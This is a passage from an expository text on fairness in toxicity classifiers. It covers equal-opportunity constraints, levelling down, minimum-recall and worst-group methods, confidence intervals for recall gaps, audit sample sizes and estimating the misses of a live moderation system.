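*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* proves that, for some data distributions, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant classifier. This holds even for classifiers that decide partly at random. Such a distribution exists whenever the features other than the group can take at least two values.

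The theorem's proof uses data in which comments with identical features can have different labels. The theorem depends on this uncertainty, because if a comment's features always determined whether it was toxic, a perfect classifier would have a recall of 100% in both groups.

The paper also gives a small example with two groups and one yes-or-no feature. Here it is as 160 comments:

| Group | Feature | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic |
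|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| First | 1 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Second | 0 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Second | 1 | 40 | 32 | 80% |

Since 104 of the 160 comments are toxic, the best constant classifier flags everything, makes 56 errors and has an accuracy of 65%. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier leaves the 60 comments in the first row unflagged. It makes 50 errors, for an accuracy of 68.75%, but its recall is 36% in the first group and 100% in the second.

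With equal recall, the classifier cannot exceed 65% accuracy, which it reaches by flagging everything. If recall then drops by one percentage point in both groups, the classifier misses 0.42 more toxic comments in the first group. If it takes them from the first row, it also stops flagging 0.51 harmless ones, so the group has 0.09 fewer errors. In the second group, it misses 0.62 more toxic comments and stops flagging at most 0.21 harmless ones, which adds at least 0.41 errors. Total errors therefore rise by at least 0.32. Each further one-point drop adds at least as many errors, because the classifier has already stopped flagging the comments with the most harmless ones per toxic one.

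In the first example, the model ends up flagging nothing because toxic comments are rare, and in the second it ends up flagging everything because they are common. Most comment sections are closer to the first. The theorem doesn't establish how often real data have this property, and a model with sharper scores is less likely to be affected by it.

### The levelling-down objection

In the example with 2,000 comments, requiring equal recall while maximizing accuracy reduced B's recall from 77% to zero and left A's at zero. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods do this routinely.

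A system that screens for lung cancer might miss more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could first raise recall for Black patients by reclassifying uncertain cases as high risk, accepting some false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

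Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down results from pursuing equality and accuracy together. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is uncertain, and every group has uncertain cases. Raising the lower group's recall a little and lowering the other's a little therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising the lower recall all the way to match the higher. They cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors that this strategy is optimal for a well-calibrated model.

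The invented comments show the difference in loss even when the developer cares about recall. Suppose a miss adds twice as much loss as a false flag.

| Choice | Recall, A | Recall, B | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69% | 77% | 100 | 100 | 172 |
| Lower B's recall to A's | 69% | 69% | 94 | 96 | 180 |
| Raise A's recall to B's | 77% | 77% | 105 | 326 | 389 |

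The method lowers B's recall because this worsens overall performance much less than raising A's would. People who mention or belong to A gain nothing, and the site misses six more toxic comments about B. The only people who benefit are the writers of four harmless comments about B that the classifier no longer flags. In cancer screening, the corresponding benefit would be fewer needless follow-up tests.

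Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory examples from Fairlearn and AIF360. In the Fairlearn example, which predicts income, enforcing equal recall raised women's recall and lowered men's. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether women's recall could have risen without lowering men's. Their clearest evidence of harm comes from a study of computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and co-authors, in which most fairness methods narrowed the recall gap while lowering average recall in every group. A reader who sees only the gap would count all of these results as improvements.

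Levelling down has also occurred in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta adopted a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparity the settlement measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for how many people the ads should reach.

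### Replies from egalitarians

A strict egalitarian values only equality. On that view, a classifier that misses all abuse of both groups is better than one that protects only B. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers hold this position. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can agree that levelling down improves an outcome in one respect and still consider the outcome worse overall.

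Critics of egalitarianism often deny that equality is better in any respect when it comes from making some people worse off and no one better off. They rely on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Neither these critics nor pluralist egalitarians, who value welfare as well as equality, have reason to prefer the classifier that flags nothing.

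Levelling down is easier to defend when it serves some further purpose. One such purpose is to remove a privilege that a society cannot extend to everyone. Few American colleges could fund every sports team as generously as their leading men's teams, so fair funding may require cutting some budgets. Another is to apply pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer might similarly hold back a model's performance for its best-served group, so that the company could not profit from the model until it worked for other groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify levelling down, but find that fairness researchers seldom offer them.

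They also argue that good performance in cancer screening isn't scarce, since finding a man's cancer doesn't prevent doctors from finding a woman's. Content moderation can be different when people have to review each flag. Suppose the site in the example can review only 110 comments. It would catch the most abuse by reviewing B's suspicious batch and 10 comments from A's. That would catch 64 toxic comments, with recall of 7% for A and 77% for B. With equal recall, it would review 58 comments about A and 52 about B, and catch about 54 toxic comments, 40% in each group. B loses protection, but the reviewers spend that time on A instead, so this is redistribution rather than levelling down.

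Some researchers have tried to keep equality as a goal while ruling out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at how the group would fare without any fairness requirement. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that even rules meant to help the worst-off can level down if they require equality between groups. It adds a requirement that every group's result exceed a fixed minimum. The baseline rule can lead to a very high cost. In the table above, only the choice with a cost of 389 gives equal recall without lowering any group's recall.

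### The incentive to predict better

In the credit study, Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity gives a lender a reason to collect better data. The criterion also becomes easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate.

The example with 2,000 comments supports this argument. Suppose a developer finds a way to split A's suspicious batch into 50 comments with a 70% chance of being toxic and 50 with a 10% chance. Without the constraint, the lowest possible number of errors falls by 20, from 116 to 96. With the constraint, it falls by about 36, from 136 to about 100. The constraint therefore nearly doubles the reduction in errors from better prediction in A. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint now has a recall of 60%, up from zero.

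The incentive to improve the model works only if the developer cares about the errors that compliance adds. Before the improvement, complying with equal opportunity by flagging nothing added 20 errors in 2,000 comments, which raised the error rate by one percentage point. A company under pressure to show a small gap might well accept that increase instead of paying for better data. If misses are weighted more heavily, flagging nothing carries a larger penalty, and the company has a stronger reason to improve the model.

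Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible. They prove that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the adjusted classifier is close to the best one that satisfies the criterion. But they warn that the adjusted classifier may not be "good in an absolute sense".

### Giving misses a higher cost

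Delaney and colleagues tested how the choice of metric to maximize affects a toxicity classifier. They trained a version of BERT on Jigsaw comments that mention Christians, Muslims or other religious groups. They chose thresholds that maximized accuracy, F1 or balanced accuracy while keeping the recall gap under 5 points on validation data. For comparison, they trained a model with a penalty for unequal recall.

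Recall is not reported, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy and balanced accuracy. Both are averages of recall and the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy weights the two equally, while accuracy weights them by class size, and 648 of the 5,315 test comments are toxic. The last two columns of the table come from solving these two equations.

| Method | Recall gap (points) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
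|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.3 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 75% | 25% |
| Penalty for unequal recall | 4.6 | 82.2% | 68.8% | 51% | 13% |
| Thresholds, maximizing accuracy | 2.4 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 23% | 2% |
| Thresholds, maximizing F1 | 3.8 | 85.0% | 69.5% | 49% | 10% |
| Thresholds, maximizing balanced accuracy | 4.8 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 72% | 23% |

(The gap is the average difference in recall between pairs of groups.)

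Maximizing accuracy cut recall from 75% to 23%, but it also gave the smallest gap and the highest accuracy, so someone comparing classifiers on those two measures alone would choose this one. Its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 87.8% that flagging nothing would have achieved.

Maximizing balanced accuracy works like a cost-weighted loss. Because toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones here, each miss counts as much as about seven false flags. The resulting classifier caught about 465 of the 648 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 1,090 harmless ones, while the classifier that maximized accuracy caught 146 and wrongly flagged 72. The extra false flags may be acceptable if a person reviews each flagged comment, but not if the site deletes flagged comments automatically.

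A higher recall needn't come with a larger gap. When Delaney and colleagues compared comments about Black and Asian people, maximizing accuracy gave a gap of 2.1 points and a recall of about 26%. Maximizing balanced accuracy gave a gap of 0.4 points and a recall of just over two-thirds. But the test set contained only 25 toxic comments about Asian people. When the researchers repeated the balanced accuracy test using the true groups instead of guessed ones, the gap was 20.5 points. The gaps are too unstable to rank the methods, but the difference in recall is much larger and also appeared for religion.

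Narrowing the gap between groups does not make a weak model accurate. In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) estimate which training examples contribute most to unfairness and adjust the model as if it had been trained without them. They tested the method on Civil Comments, comparing comments that mention Muslims with all others. For one version of BERT, the sum of the gaps in recall and false positive rate fell from 31 points to 12.5, while balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 57.3% to 58.6%. A constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50%. At 58.6%, the share of toxic comments the model flagged was only 17 points higher than the share of harmless ones it flagged.

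### Setting a minimum recall for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality requirement with a minimum rate for every group, which they call levelling up. For a toxicity classifier, the developer might require recall of at least 60% in each group and then maximize accuracy. Lowering the better-served group's recall does not help meet this requirement.

In the example with 2,000 comments, the best classifier with a 60% minimum has a recall of 60% for A and 77% for B. It makes 133 errors, three fewer than flagging nothing. A developer applying an equal opportunity constraint would reject this classifier because of its 17-point recall gap and select the one that flags nothing, which catches no abuse.

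Delaney and colleagues measured how such minimums affect accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using classifiers that recognize 26 attributes such as blond hair. With separate thresholds for men and for everyone else, average accuracy was 89.9% when each group's recall had to reach 50%. It fell to 87.3% with a minimum of 75%, to 81.8% with 90% and to 76.9% with 95%. Shifting one shared threshold gave lower accuracy at every minimum, for example 77.6% instead of 81.8% when the minimum was 90%.

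A minimum recall doesn't completely rule out levelling down. Delaney and colleagues point out that if a group's recall is already above the minimum, the search may lower it towards the minimum to gain accuracy. Their toolkit has an option that prevents this by not letting the share of positive decisions fall in any group.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach, minimax fairness, tries to make the worst-served group's result as good as possible. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this from levelling up. Minimax methods treat low accuracy or high training loss as the harm, while levelling up lets the developer choose a specific harm, such as low recall.

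The effect of minimax training depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If the groups are comments about A and comments about B, a flexible model trained in the ordinary way usually does about as well as it can for each, and minimax training changes little. When toxic comments are rare, a model can also have a low error rate despite low recall. Researchers therefore often treat toxic comments about B as a separate group from harmless comments about B.

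With groups defined this way, Delaney and colleagues compared two uses of their thresholds on 14 CelebA attributes. One maximized accuracy while limiting the recall gap, and the other maximized the lowest accuracy on the positive or negative cases of any group.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.1% | 64.1% | 16.5 |
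| Limit on the recall gap | 92.8% | 72.3% | 3.2 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 90.9% | 85.8% | 3.5 |

The two adjusted versions have almost the same gap, but the worst-off group does far better under the second, though overall accuracy drops by about two points. In another comparison, with 32 attributes and four groups, limiting the gap reduced it from 24.7 points to 3.9 but lowered the worst-off group's accuracy from 61.7% to 54.2%. The thresholds that targeted the worst-off group raised its accuracy to 78.5% and still reduced the gap to 5.6 points.

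These tests used photographs, and results for toxic comments are less encouraging. In Surana's study, Group DRO, a method of this kind, left calibration poor for every group. It also gave scores above 0.99 to a few percent of the harmless comments about white, Muslim and gay people, which standard training never did.

A model can meet a minimum recall or a worst-group target by flagging every comment, which gives each group a recall of 100%. *Resource-constrained Fairness* argues that limited resources prevent this in practice, and that developers should build the limit into the method. Delaney and colleagues do so by maximizing the worst-served group's recall while capping the share of cases the model can flag. The solution generally has equal recall in every group, because if one group had a higher recall, some of its flags could be used to raise the lowest recall instead. In the example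 with 2,000 comments, a cap of 110 flags gives both A and B a recall of 40%, which satisfies equal opportunity exactly and is the highest recall that the reviewers' time allows.

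## Estimating recall and the gap from a sample

A test set is a sample of the comments a classifier will have to judge, and another sample would give somewhat different recalls. Only toxic comments count towards recall, so the sampling error in a group's recall depends on how many toxic comments the test set has for that group. The running example has 1,000 comments about group B, but only the 100 toxic ones count towards B's recall.

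### Standard errors of a recall and of a gap

A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. For a group with n toxic comments and a recall of r,

SE(recall) = √[r(1 − r)/n].

If the two groups' comments are separate samples, the squared standard errors add up:

SE(gap) = √[SE(recall in A)² + SE(recall in B)²].

For the high-recall model, the standard error of recall is 2.8 points in A and 4.5 in B, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points for the gap. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated gap is 8 points, plus or minus about 10. For the low-recall model, the estimated gap is 1 point, plus or minus about 5.

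| | High-recall model | Low-recall model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in A minus recall in B | 8 points | 1 point |
| 95% interval | −2.4 to 18.4 | −3.9 to 5.9 |
| Recall in B divided by recall in A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval | 0.78 to 1.04 | 0.26 to 2.5 |

Both intervals for the gap include zero, so 300 toxic comments are too few to show that either model has unequal recall. But the low-recall model's interval is less than half as wide, even though both models were tested on the same comments. The width depends on r(1 − r), which is largest at a recall of 50% and falls towards zero as recall approaches 0% or 100%. At a recall of 80%, r(1 − r) is 0.16, and at 5% it is 0.0475. The less useful model has both a smaller gap and a narrower interval, so it looks more certain to be fair.

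The ratio gives the opposite impression. The low-recall model might catch toxic comments about B at a quarter of the rate for A, or at two and a half times the rate. (Those limits are rough, because the model caught only four toxic comments about B.)

### When the normal approximation fails

These intervals assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a classifier catches or misses very few toxic comments. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use the bell curve only if there are at least 30 cases of each outcome in both groups, and a Bayesian method otherwise. For recall, their rule would require at least 30 catches and 30 misses in each group, but the low-recall model has only 10 catches in A and 4 in B.

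The approximation fails when the measured recall is zero. If a classifier catches none of 100 toxic comments, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. But a classifier with a true recall of 3% would miss all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the tested classifier's true recall may be as high as about 3%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true recalls are compatible with the observed count, and calculating the standard error at each of those recalls instead of at the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

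[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For the 4 catches out of 100, Wilson's method gives 1.6% to 9.8%, whereas the bell curve gives 0.2% to 7.8%. For 0 out of 100, Wilson's method gives 0% to 3.7%, which is slightly more cautious than the limit above. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) compares the two methods on samples of 20. On average, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 85.1% of the time with the bell curve and 95.3% with Wilson's method. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval is another option, but *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that it is generally considered too wide unless the sample is large.

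An auditor can use Robert Newcombe's method to combine two Wilson intervals into an interval for the gap. For the low-recall model, that interval is −5.3 to 5.6 points.

The bootstrap is more flexible. The auditor draws comments from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. This works even if some comments mention both groups. If a few authors wrote many of the comments, the auditor can resample authors instead of comments. The bootstrap also allows a valid comparison of two models on the same comments.

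But the bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of data. If the classifier caught none of the positives in the sample, it also catches none in any resample, so the interval is again 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested sample sizes from 3 to 100 and found that only Wilson and Bayesian intervals were reliable when samples were small.

A group can also be too small for any method to detect a problem. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before a test can find discrimination. By the same reasoning, low recall makes even a total failure in one group hard to detect. Suppose a classifier misses every toxic comment in one small group. If its recall elsewhere is known to be 80%, three missed comments are enough to show a difference, but if its recall elsewhere is 5%, it takes 72.

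### How many comments an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know the high-recall model's gap to within 5 points either way. With equal numbers of toxic comments in each group, the requirement is

n = 1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.05² ≈ 560 toxic comments per group.

If 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, that means labelling about 7,000 comments per group, more than ten times as many as any identity group has in Surana's test set. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many comments. For the low-recall model, about 130 toxic comments per group are enough for a 5-point margin.

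An auditor may instead want a good chance of detecting a gap of a given size. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the sample size this requires. The auditor chooses the largest tolerable gap and the gap they expect to find, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them. Each group's variance is r(1 − r) divided by its base rate, because a lower base rate means fewer toxic comments in a sample of a given size.

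In the running example, an auditor needs about 6,600 comments to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that an 8-point gap is greater than zero. To show that the same gap is greater than 5 points, the auditor needs about 47,000.

In the best split, each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its variance. Of the 6,600 comments, about 2,500 should mention A and 4,000 should mention B, because toxic comments about B are rarer and recall for B is closer to 50%. Singh and colleagues suggest a small pilot study if the auditor has no earlier estimates of recall. In their example, which predicts income, auditing recall took about 1.6 times as many cases as auditing demographic parity.

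### Finding what a live system missed

The toxic comments a classifier misses are easy to count in a labelled test set. On a live site, reviewers mostly see comments that the classifier flagged or users reported, so a toxic comment that was neither flagged nor reported goes unrecorded.

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, explain that confirmed reports set an upper limit on recall. If a site correctly removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports of items it had left up, its recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. This limit is valid only if the million includes every correct removal, however it was made. True recall may be far lower, because nobody knows how many misses went unreported.

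Comparing these ceilings between groups can mislead. Suppose users report 20 of the high-recall model's 40 misses in A but only 5 of its 28 misses in B. An auditor who counts only reported misses gets a recall of 160/180, or 89%, for A and 72/77, or 94%, for B. Group B appears better protected even though its true recall is 8 points lower. Agarwal and colleagues say that their method must not be used as evidence of fairness between groups.

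The remedy is to label a random sample of the comments left up. Wei, Zufall and Jia demonstrated this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of the EU law that requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. By the standard formula, labeling about 2,250 of those comments at random is enough to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, which would place recall between 29% and 38%.

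(Wei and colleagues call the 4.1% the "false negative rate". By the usual definition, the filter's false negative rate is 67%.)

Random sampling spends most of the labels on obviously harmless comments. Stratified sampling divides the comments into bins, or strata, usually by a classifier's score, and samples each one separately. Suppose a site's reviewers have confirmed 6,000 toxic comments about group B among those its classifier flagged, and another 90,000 comments about B are still up:

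| Stratum | Comments left up | Labelled | Toxic in sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 5,000 | 500 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Lower scores | 85,000 | 500 | 5 | 850 |
| Total | 90,000 | 1,000 | 155 | 2,350 |

Each labelled comment in the first stratum represents 10 comments, and each in the second represents 170. The auditor therefore estimates 150 × 10 + 5 × 170 = 2,350 misses and a recall of 6,000/8,350, or 72%. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate that 15.5% of the 90,000 comments are toxic and that recall is 30%.

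The 95% interval for recall runs from about 66% to 79%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five toxic comments in the lower stratum, since each represents so many others. Labelling about 210 comments near the threshold and 790 below it would have given a more precise estimate. Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot sample in each stratum to find a good split. In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels.

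Pinterest uses a similar method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more likely to sample widely viewed and high-risk items, then weights each item to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, and experts check the labels. The system then estimates the share of views that go to violating content, which was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

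Labelling mistakes matter more when misses are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 400 toxic comments and leaves up 100,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. Its recall is 80%. If labellers wrongly call just 0.1% of the harmless comments toxic, they add about 100 false misses, and the estimate drops to 67%. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f),

where f is the labeller's false positive rate and s the share of violations it recognizes. If labels are biased against one group, f and s differ between groups, and each group needs its own correction.

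### The largest gap among many groups

Auditors who compare many groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest recall, as Fairlearn does. Chance alone makes some measured recalls high and others low, and this difference is calculated from the two extremes. The table shows the average gap an auditor would measure if every group had 100 toxic comments and the same true recall.

| Number of groups | True recall 80% | True recall 5% |
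|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 14.9 points | 8.1 points |

(Figures use the normal approximation.)

The true gap is zero throughout. The upward bias in the estimated gap grows with the number of groups and is again smaller for the model with lower recall.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined. They recommend using the variance of recall across groups, because its bias is easy to subtract:

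corrected variance = observed variance of the recalls − average of r(1 − r)/n over the groups,

with negative results set to zero.

Suppose four groups have recalls of 72%, 76%, 84% and 88%, so the largest gap is 16 points and the observed variance is 53.3 squared points. With 100 toxic comments per group, the average sampling variance is 15.6. Subtracting it leaves a corrected estimate of 37.7, or a standard deviation of about 6 points between groups. With 25 toxic comments per group, the sampling variance is 62.4, which is more than the observed variance, so the corrected estimate is zero and the 16-point gap is no larger than chance would typically produce.

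A bootstrap interval for this variance needs a second correction because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical performance. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it in over 99% of runs. On census data, a model's recall appeared to vary significantly by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

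Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, point out that p-values are too small if an auditor picks the two groups furthest apart and tests them on the same data. The auditor can avoid this by picking the pair on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Leaving out small groups also reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalize the people in them.

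### Showing that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that recall is equal across groups and rejects that assumption only if the data give strong enough evidence against it. A nonsignificant result may mean that the gap is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. The high-recall model's gap isn't significantly different from zero, yet it could be as large as 18 points. A company could therefore make its model more likely to pass by collecting less data.

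An equivalence test assumes that the true gap is at least as large as a margin, unless the data show otherwise. The auditor sets this margin in advance as the largest acceptable gap in either direction. The assumption is rejected only if two one-sided tests show that the gap is below the upper limit and above the lower one. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains.

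Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use this approach to audit insurance prices, and allow three verdicts. A system passes if the interval is entirely inside the margin and fails if it is entirely outside. Anything else is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. Here are the verdicts for the two toxicity models with a margin of 5 points, assuming that the measured recalls stay the same as the test set grows:

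| Toxic comments in A and B | High-recall model | Low-recall model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | −0.7 to 16.7: insufficient | −3.1 to 5.1: insufficient |
| 400 and 200 | 1.8 to 14.2: insufficient | −1.9 to 3.9: pass |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 5.2 to 10.8: fail | −0.3 to 2.3: pass |

The low-recall model needs a test set only slightly larger than the original to pass. Even when recall is exactly equal in both groups, a model with 80% recall needs about 1,100 toxic comments per group for an 80% chance of passing, while one with 5% recall needs about 330.

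Checking only whether the measured gap is below 5 points is much less reliable. Zhang and Chu ran the same trained models with different numerical precision, which changes how a computer rounds its calculations. In one case, this changed a language model's equalized odds gap from 5.15 points to 3.94, turning a fail into a pass. At the thresholds they had fixed in advance, such reversals occurred only where the sampling interval already included 5 points, meaning the sample could not establish whether the true gap was below 5 points.

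A classifier that flags none of the toxic comments in the original test set also passes an equivalence test. The 90% interval for its gap, computed with Wilson limits, is −2.6 to 1.3 points, well within the margin.

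## Reading the gap beside recall and false alarms

A classifier that flags nothing can pass even a careful test of its recall gap, so an auditor has to look at other figures first. It also helps to set a minimum recall before seeing the results, because an auditor who has already seen a gap of 1 point may be tempted to set the minimum low enough for that model to pass.

### An order for reading the results

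1. Before the test, set a minimum recall that every group must reach, based on the harm that misses and false flags do.
2. Print recall, false positive rate and precision for each group, with a confidence interval for each figure.
3. Drop any model whose recall is below the minimum in any group.
4. Compare the remaining models by recall gap and recall ratio.
5. Repeat the comparison with the models' thresholds adjusted so that they have the same recall or flag the same share of comments.
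6. If one model has a smaller gap than another, check whether the worse-served group gained or the better-served group lost.

Some of this is already standard advice. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* is a tool that breaks a classifier's results down by group. Its guide recommends doing this for every metric a developer already uses, at several thresholds, and says that both false alarms and missed cases matter in comment moderation.

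For the two models in the running example, the printout would look like this:

| | High-recall model, A | High-recall model, B | Low-recall model, A | Low-recall model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% (74–85) | 72% (63–80) | 5% (3–9) | 4% (2–10) |
| False positive rate | 8% (6.3–10.1) | 6% (4.6–7.7) | 0.5% (0.2–1.3) | 0.4% (0.2–1.1) |
| Precision | 71.4% (65–77) | 57.1% (48–65) | 71.4% (45–88) | 50% (22–78) |

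(Brackets give 95% Wilson intervals.)

The auditor can be fairly sure that the low-recall model's recall gap is small. But the model flagged only 14 comments about A and 8 about B, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is very uncertain.

### Setting the minimum recall

The minimum should reflect how much worse a missed toxic comment is than a false flag. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a decision threshold from costs of this kind. Suppose a miss is c times as costly as a false flag, and a comment has a probability q of being toxic. Leaving it up costs q × c on average, and flagging it costs 1 − q. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

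q ≥ 1/(1 + c).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm (c = 4), the site should flag any comment with at least a 20% chance of being toxic. The site can apply that threshold to its current classifier and measure recall over all groups together. A minimum recall far below that figure would allow models that miss abuse the site has already decided is worth catching. The formula doesn't determine c, and people who are targets of abuse may set it much higher than the site's owners do.

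Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, judges a cutoff by its costs in this way. The paper examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had counted scores above 4 as high risk, and some critics preferred a cutoff of 7. Chouldechova objects that the error rates at 7 don't fit published estimates, in which a miss costs between 2.6 and 15 or more times as much as a false alarm. By the formula above, those ratios imply calling a defendant high risk at a probability between 28% and 6% or less. This objection doesn't depend on how the higher cutoff affects the gap between Black and white defendants.

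Suppose the site sets a minimum recall of 60%. The high-recall model meets it in both groups, since even the lower ends of its intervals are 74% and 63%. The low-recall model clearly fails in both, since the upper ends of its intervals are 9% and 10%. With a minimum of 70%, the high-recall model's result for B would be unclear. Its measured recall of 72% is above the minimum, but the test set would need about 1,900 toxic comments about B, instead of 100, to show that the true recall is too.

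### Four pairs of recalls

Here is how the procedure sorts four possible results on the same 300 toxic comments:

| Recall in A and B | Gap (points) | Ratio | Toxic comments caught | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 72% | 8 | 0.90 | 232 | Keep, and investigate the misses in B |
| 5% and 4% | 1 | 0.80 | 14 | Reject |
| 72% and 72% | 0 | 1.00 | 216 | Usually worse than 80% and 72% |
| 80% and 78% | 2 | 0.98 | 238 | Best, if B's false positive rate is acceptable |

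Recall of 80% for group A and 72% for group B meets the minimum in both groups. The 8-point gap is a good reason for the developer to read the 28 missed comments about B and look for a pattern, such as a slur missing from the training data, but not to switch to a model that catches less abuse of both groups.

The model with recalls of **5% and 4%** falls below the minimum, so the auditor doesn't check its gap. Even without a minimum, the ratio would have shown that B is relatively worse off under this model than under the high-recall one.

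A model with recalls of **72% in A and 72% in B** satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but it does so by levelling down, missing 16 more toxic comments about A than the high-recall model and catching no more about B. The change might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough false flags. If one miss counts as much as four false flags, it would have to prevent more than 64, and the high-recall model makes only 64 in A. The verdict also depends on the alternative, since the same model would be a clear improvement if the site's current classifier had recalls of 60% and 72%.

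The model with recall of **80% and 78%** narrows the gap by catching six more toxic comments about B. At the same cost ratio, catching those six justifies up to 24 extra false flags, which would raise B's false positive rate from 6% to 8.7%. If the rate rises above that, the site should keep the model with the 8-point gap.

Six comments is also a small number. Since both models judged the same comments, the auditor can count those on which they disagree. If the new model catches everything the old one caught and six more, a split that one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it gains 12 and loses 6, that rises to 24%, so the improvement may well be luck.

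A single subtraction shows where a smaller gap came from:

change in gap = change in A's recall − change in B's recall.

The change in the gap equals the change in A's recall minus the change in B's, as long as A's recall is at least as high as B's before and after. Going from the high-recall model to 72% for A and 72% for B changes the gap by −8 − 0 = −8 points, all from A's loss. Going to 80% and 78% changes it by 0 − 6 = −6 points, all from B's gain. Going to the low-recall model changes it by −75 − (−68) = −7 points, because A lost 75 points of recall and B lost 68.

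### Matching the models before comparing them

A model's gap depends on both its threshold and how it scores comments, so the gaps of two models with different thresholds aren't directly comparable. The high-recall model flags 350 of the 2,000 comments, while the low-recall model flags 22.

The auditor could crudely match the two models by keeping a random 22 of the high-recall model's 350 flags, so that both flag the same number of comments. The high-recall model's expected recall would then fall to 5.0% in A and 4.5% in B, a gap of 0.5 points and a ratio of 0.90. The low-recall model has a gap of 1 point and a ratio of 0.80, so it would no longer have the smaller gap.

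If the models give scores, the auditor can move their thresholds instead. For example, an old model might have the bell curves from the threshold sweep, with mean scores of 1.5 for toxic comments about A and 1 for those about B. A new model that raises B's mean to 1.3 treats the groups more alike.

| Threshold | Old model: recall in A and B | Old model: gap | New model: recall in A and B | New model: gap |
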